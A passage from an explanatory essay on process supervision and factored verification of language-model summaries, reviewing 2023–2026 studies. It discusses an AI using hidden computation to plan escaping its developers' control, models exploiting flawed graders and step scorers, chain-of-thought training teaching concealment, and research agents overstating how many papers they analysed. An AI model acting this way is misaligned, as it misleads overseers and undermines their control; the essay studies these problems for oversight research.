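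They tested the method by having Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, write short biographies. An automatic fact-checker looked up evidence and measured the share of facts that had support. The share was 55.9% for the first drafts and 60.8% when the model wrote and answered its questions in one prompt. Answering each question in a separate prompt, without showing the model its draft, raised the share to 63.7%, and adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%. The biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, but supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8, so most of what the method removed was unsupported.

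These results support the use of separate calls, and they have an advantage over George and Stuhlmüller's experiment because one system criticised the biographies and a different one scored them. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tended to confirm whatever fact the question contained. George and Stuhlmüller's checker answers yes or no, but when GPT-4 was given the source, it made the opposite mistake and rejected claims too often.

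### Hallucination in summaries since 2023

More recent studies found that newer models still add unsupported claims to scientific summaries, though the rates depend heavily on what counts as unsupported. For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 statements that a language model had written about the contributions of 50 papers. They rated 91.7% as fully supported and the rest as partially supported. George and Stuhlmüller's checker would have counted the partially supported statements as hallucinations.

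Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise clinical trial records for doctors, patients and insurers. Williams told the models not to add anything from outside the record. Unsupported claims were still the most serious of six kinds of problem, with an average score of 1.55 on a scale where 3 means fully faithful and 1 a clear violation. This score comes from one annotator and 51 outputs, so it is weak evidence of the exact rate.

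Peters and Chin-Yee ran a much larger test for exaggeration, one of the subtle errors on George and Stuhlmüller's list. Their *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than the original's, such as "the treatment helps patients" where the original said "the treatment helped these patients". Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, so a general request for accuracy backfired, as plain self-correction had.

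Claude 2 did well on this measure, with broad conclusions in 105 of its summaries, compared with 108 of the 200 abstracts. Its poor result in 2023 therefore doesn't mean it was worse at every kind of faithfulness. By December 2025, Elicit rated another Claude model, Opus 4.5, above Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 for writing reports with fewer hallucinations.

Whether a broader conclusion is a hallucination can depend on how a reader interprets it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) proposes an "ambiguous" label for sentences that are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. A yes-or-no checker has to label such sentences either faithful or unfaithful, which may explain some of the disagreements between GPT-4 and the people who checked its work.

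### Later tests of claim-by-claim checking

Newer models are fairly reliable at checking single claims. *ReLay* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to compare claims from plain-language summaries with the original abstracts. Its verdicts matched the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 claims, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. George and Stuhlmüller had found that non-expert contractors agreed with each other on only 38% of unsupported claims.

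Splitting the text into claims also works well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from longer answers. They found one claim that misstated the original, 13 that were unclear without their context, and three omissions.

The evidence the checker receives with each claim seems to matter more. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found in its experiments that splitting a claim improved accuracy only when each part came with its own matching evidence. When every part came with the evidence for the whole claim, splitting did not help and sometimes hurt. George and Stuhlmüller's summaries of papers met this condition fairly well, because the checker received each sentence with only the abstracts it cited, but on HaluEval it received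 the whole article with every claim.

A second check can reduce false alarms. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 extracts claims from AI-written papers and marks those that contradict the original paper. A coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then re-examines each marked claim with access to the original's text, code and figures. Using models from different companies makes them less likely to make the same mistakes.

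Claim-by-claim checking often misses what a text leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested language models on answers that covered only half of a reference text. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled only 16% of these answers as incomplete when it split the answer into claims and checked each one, but 87% when it split the reference and looked for each point in the answer. Factored verification splits only the summary, so a revision can lower the error count by deleting a flagged sentence instead of correcting it. George and Stuhlmüller did not report how many claims the summaries had before and after revision, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from deletion.

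## How far the results support process supervision

For process supervision to work as Stuhlmüller and Byun hope, people must be able to find errors using the visible steps, small checks must be enough to oversee strong models, and the resulting systems must be safe and competitive. The 2023 papers give some evidence on each point, but their experiments used fairly easy tasks and models that are now old.

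### Finding errors when nobody knows the answer

Reppert and colleagues found real errors by reading execution traces, but they used the gold standards to decide which repairs worked. Their choice of which steps to keep therefore depended on outcomes as well as on process supervision.

Some of the errors would have been visible without gold standards. For the azithromycin trial, an earlier step described identical bottles, but the conclusion was that participants could tell which arm they were in. A reader can see this contradiction without knowing whether the trial used a placebo. The adherence errors were harder to see, because "not mentioned" was a correct answer for the paragraph the baseline had picked. A reader would have to search the rest of the paper or already know the answer to find the mistake.

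A model can also get every step right and still reach a wrong answer. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Ofir Press and colleagues found that when a language model had answered every sub-question correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time.

Developers could build a program on questions with known answers and then use it on questions without them. The repairs from the participant task carried over to QASPER, but those questions could also be answered from a passage in a paper. Neither 2023 paper tests its method on anything like a long-range forecast. A more modest test would compare the repairs made by developers who had the gold standards with those made by developers from whom they were withheld.

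In the June 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Byun said one lesson from ICE was that going through a model's steps in order is an inefficient way to find a fault, because the reader has to repeat the work, and that it becomes impractical as traces grow. Byun would add independent checks, such as changing an input to see how much the conclusion changes, or looking for conclusions that contradict each other. Stuhlmüller would also break a task down in several ways and see whether the answers agree. None of these checks requires a gold standard, but a system that makes the same mistake every time could pass them all.

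### Whether small checks can oversee strong models

George and Stuhlmüller present factored critiques as a step toward scalable oversight, the supervision of models that may surpass people. They argue that supervision could improve along with the models if the approach also works on richer tasks.

George and Stuhlmüller's experience suggests that people need help with checking. Their non-expert contractors agreed with each other on only 38% of unsupported claims, and they write that they would probably have missed many of the subtle errors without GPT-4's critiques. They note that experts could do the checking for now, but not if models surpass the best experts.

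People also disagree about much simpler material. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had raters look for faulty steps in solutions to grade-school problems. For one model, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning was 2.1% if two raters had to agree on the error and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

The best evidence in George and Stuhlmüller's paper therefore supports using critiques to help people find errors. Judging an objection is easier than finding the error, and a person can discard the bad objections, which made up about a third of GPT-4's. But the person must still be able to follow the argument, and scalable oversight requires more than that.

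ChatGPT's criticism of GPT-4's summaries was the closest the experiment came to a weak supervisor overseeing a strong model. Hallucinations fell by 23%, by GPT-4's count. This is encouraging, but ChatGPT's task was easy because it only had to compare each sentence with the abstracts cited in that sentence.

George and Stuhlmüller ask whether developers could fine-tune a model on revised summaries and repeat the cycle, so that each round removes subtler errors. In the 2026 interview, however, Stuhlmüller pointed out that a check good enough to find mistakes in a finished model can still be too weak to train on, because the model will learn to exploit any flaw in the check.

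Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured this effect. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with a stronger model standing in for a human expert. When they used the small model's own grades as the reward, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps. Even at its best, the model made only 8% of the gain it could get from training directly on the expert's scores. When they kept retraining the grader on fresh written feedback from the expert, the model made the full gain with about a third as many expert gradings as direct training. Weak checkers may therefore reduce the amount of expert supervision needed, but they did poorly as a replacement for it.

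The wider problem of steering models on tasks beyond human supervision remains unsolved. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for doing this, and none reliably did well on the three challenges they set.

### What happens inside a step

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that process supervision mixes up a plan and a hope. Developers plan to have an AI write out each step it proposes and to check what it writes, hoping that the written steps reflect everything that matters in the computation behind them. Even if the steps are readable, a capable system with goals of its own could use the hidden part of its computation to work out how to escape its developers' control, and then write whatever served that purpose.

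Byrnes was mainly discussing a version proposed by the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI may think unseen for hours, provided that training never rewards it for the real-world results of its actions. He remarked that Stuhlmüller and Byun's version seems to depend instead on limiting the amount of hidden computation. Their 2022 post for Ought supports this reading, since they argue there that a model with limited computation and memory is less likely to build up extensive knowledge and hide it from people. The 2023 programs fitted this description well. In a typical call, the model read a few paragraphs, wrote a short answer and kept no memory.

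But small steps may be safe only because they can't do much. Byrnes writes that if each step involved little hidden computation, he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal but would also doubt that the system could do much useful work. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor can't tell without knowing a great deal about the design so far. Stuhlmüller's textbook exercise raised a similar difficulty in 2018, and none of the tasks in the 2023 papers needed that much context.

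The hidden part of each step has also grown since then. A single call to a current model can involve a long stretch of reasoning, which Stuhlmüller believes OpenAI no longer shows to ordinary customers.

A model's final answer depends more on its written steps when it answers each sub-question in a separate call. In *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning*, Anthropic researchers tested an early Claude model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They planted mistakes in its written reasoning and measured how often the final answer changed. The score was 9.6 for an ordinary chain of thought and 33.6 with separate calls.

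The researchers also added features to the prompt that pushed the model toward a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with chain of thought and by 16.0 when the model wrote and answered its sub-questions in a single call, but by only 3.6 with separate calls. On this measure, sub-questions helped only when the model used separate calls. However, accuracy on ordinary prompts was lower with separate calls (81.8%) than with chain of thought (86.0%).

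These tests address what Reppert and colleagues call causality. They don't answer Byrnes's objection, because the computation inside each call is as hidden as before.

Much later safety work relies on reading the chains of thought of more capable models. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, left an event on self-improving AI with the impression that plans for controlling it depend heavily on this kind of monitoring. But training a model on the content of its chain of thought can teach it to hide bad reasoning rather than stop doing it.

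### Competition from models trained on outcomes

Reppert and colleagues forecast that outcome-based training would "crush" process supervision unless someone built the infrastructure for process supervision. Models were then so weak that complex tasks required several model calls. The forecast has largely come true for tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and much of the reward depends on whether the final answer is right.

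Ye and Benton say that training on checkable answers has substantially improved performance in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, current models can move Bun, a large programming tool, to the language Rust in a week. They still seem to struggle with original research, though.

Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded in 2022 that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single measure. They imagined a reviewer that would reject changes that blurred a component's role, but Ivan Vendrov, commenting on their post, doubted that anyone under pressure to improve the outcome would install one. Another commenter replied that the people who maintain a system have their own reason to be cautious, because a system tuned only for results in training may misbehave in new conditions.

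Vendrov also doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. People might predict a network's failures better by knowing what it was optimised for than by reading thousands of lines of code that do the same job, so they might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome. The placebo program gives some support to both sides. Its designers were wrong about which part made it work, even though the program was small, but they discovered this by reading its traces.

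Vendrov thought process-based systems were more likely to win through specialisation. For example, a robotic arm could combine a general vision network with a general action network, and many products could share the cost of training each one. Elicit's business looks rather like this, since it builds its product from other companies' models. But those companies train the models on outcomes, so Elicit's success does not remove the hidden computation that worries Byrnes.

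### Rewarding steps during training

Step-level rewards are meant to combine the benefits of both approaches by training a model on feedback about its reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that this made little difference to the accuracy of final answers. A model trained on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong.

When a scoring model chose among 96 attempts at each problem, the model trained on final answers made reasoning mistakes in 12.4% of its correct answers, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with feedback on steps. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 12.4% is an average of the results from two ways of counting raters' objections, 2.1% and 22.8%.

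Surprisingly, scoring models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels. Using such a scoring model as the reward reduced the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%. A model can therefore learn something about good steps from final answers, at least in simple arithmetic problems.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, found a clearer advantage on harder mathematics. In one experiment, a large scoring model replaced human labellers and judged up to 200 solutions per problem. Other scoring models were trained on its verdicts, either on every step or on the whole solution. Those trained on steps did better at every amount of data. They also beat models trained on final-answer checks, but that comparison is less fair because such checks accept solutions that reach the right number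 by bad reasoning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement from human-labelled steps at about 8% and notes the high labour cost.

Researchers have since automated much of the labelling, but the models that score steps are still imperfect. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on these scores can exploit the scoring model's flaws without reasoning any better. Stuhlmüller and Byun feared this kind of gaming from outcome measures, but it can also happen when individual steps are scored.

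*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned judge with a program that checks each step against its declared input and output types. These checks leave less to exploit, though a step can return the right type of output and still be wrong. The paper also points out that for agents, which take actions instead of solving equations, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. Researchers then have to estimate the action's value from the eventual outcome, which brings back the problem of tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe.

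Stuhlmüller expected reinforcement learning to do well for a while. One heading in *Against RL*, the January 2025 post for Elicit, reads "RL will succeed before it fails". Stuhlmüller gives three reasons for the failure:

- **It learns little from each example.** This matters less in mathematics, where a computer can generate endless practice. But if a new Elicit feature fails, people can work out from that one case what went wrong and which lessons not to draw.
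- **It makes reasoning harder to read.** DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning, mixed languages and wrote poorly readable text.
- **It leads to misalignment.** Stuhlmüller considers this the most serious problem, because a blind search for reward finds ways to cheat by default.

Stuhlmüller's alternative, "System 2 learning", would have a system reflect on what the evidence justifies before it changes its beliefs. The post doesn't work out a method for this, but it suggests that the system around a language model could learn even if the model stayed fixed. By 2026, Elicit was experimenting with tables, graphs and notes that a model updates as it reads and people can inspect.

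### Checking the process or the output

In the 2026 interview, Stuhlmüller described a small test from a few days earlier. Elicit's team had asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, and then asked how many they had actually analysed. By his account, the agents typically admitted that they had not analysed 100. He blames training on outcomes, since someone who read only the finished report would not have noticed this.

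This is an anecdote from a company that sells an alternative, and an agent's admission is weak evidence in any case. Stuhlmüller says that models are "easy to push around" with follow-up questions. A record of which papers each agent opened would be stronger evidence, which is why he treats tool calls as part of the reasoning that people can check.

Elicit's remedy is a small language in which its agent writes a program, for example to screen a set of papers and then extract data from each. Byun says document 9,999 goes through the same process as document 5 because ordinary software runs the program. This guarantees that every step runs, but a model call can still misread its paper, and someone has to check that the agent wrote a suitable program. Reppert and colleagues had expected models to take over designing decompositions eventually, and hoped people would still be able to understand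 in principle how the models solved each task.

Stuhlmüller also sees promise in checking outputs, if they come with what he calls certificates of reasoning. A certificate might list the evidence a model consulted, cite the literature and show how the conclusion would change with different inputs. Someone could then check the reasoning without having watched it happen. Mathematics already has formal proofs for this purpose, but he considers the idea very underdeveloped in less exact fields.

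Certificates are most needed when a question asks whether something is absent. If a model answers that no paper refutes a claim, it has to show that its search would have found such a paper, because it can't cite a passage that proves there isn't one.

Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) presents factored verification and process supervision as two of several ways to make hard-to-verify tasks easier to verify. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* raises the possibility that some tasks look unverifiable only because of what current models are good at. If so, better models may reduce the need for these methods.

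Stuhlmüller still thinks some work should be judged by its process. In Elicit's *Planning is unsolved*, from May 2026, he argues that the planner must have followed a process one would expect to produce good plans, and that a promising plan alone is not enough. He calls the automatic checking of such processes "largely unexplored", partly because models have only recently become good enough to attempt it. He said in the interview that it is "still open" whether the answer to agents that skip their reading will come mainly from better checks on outputs or on processes.
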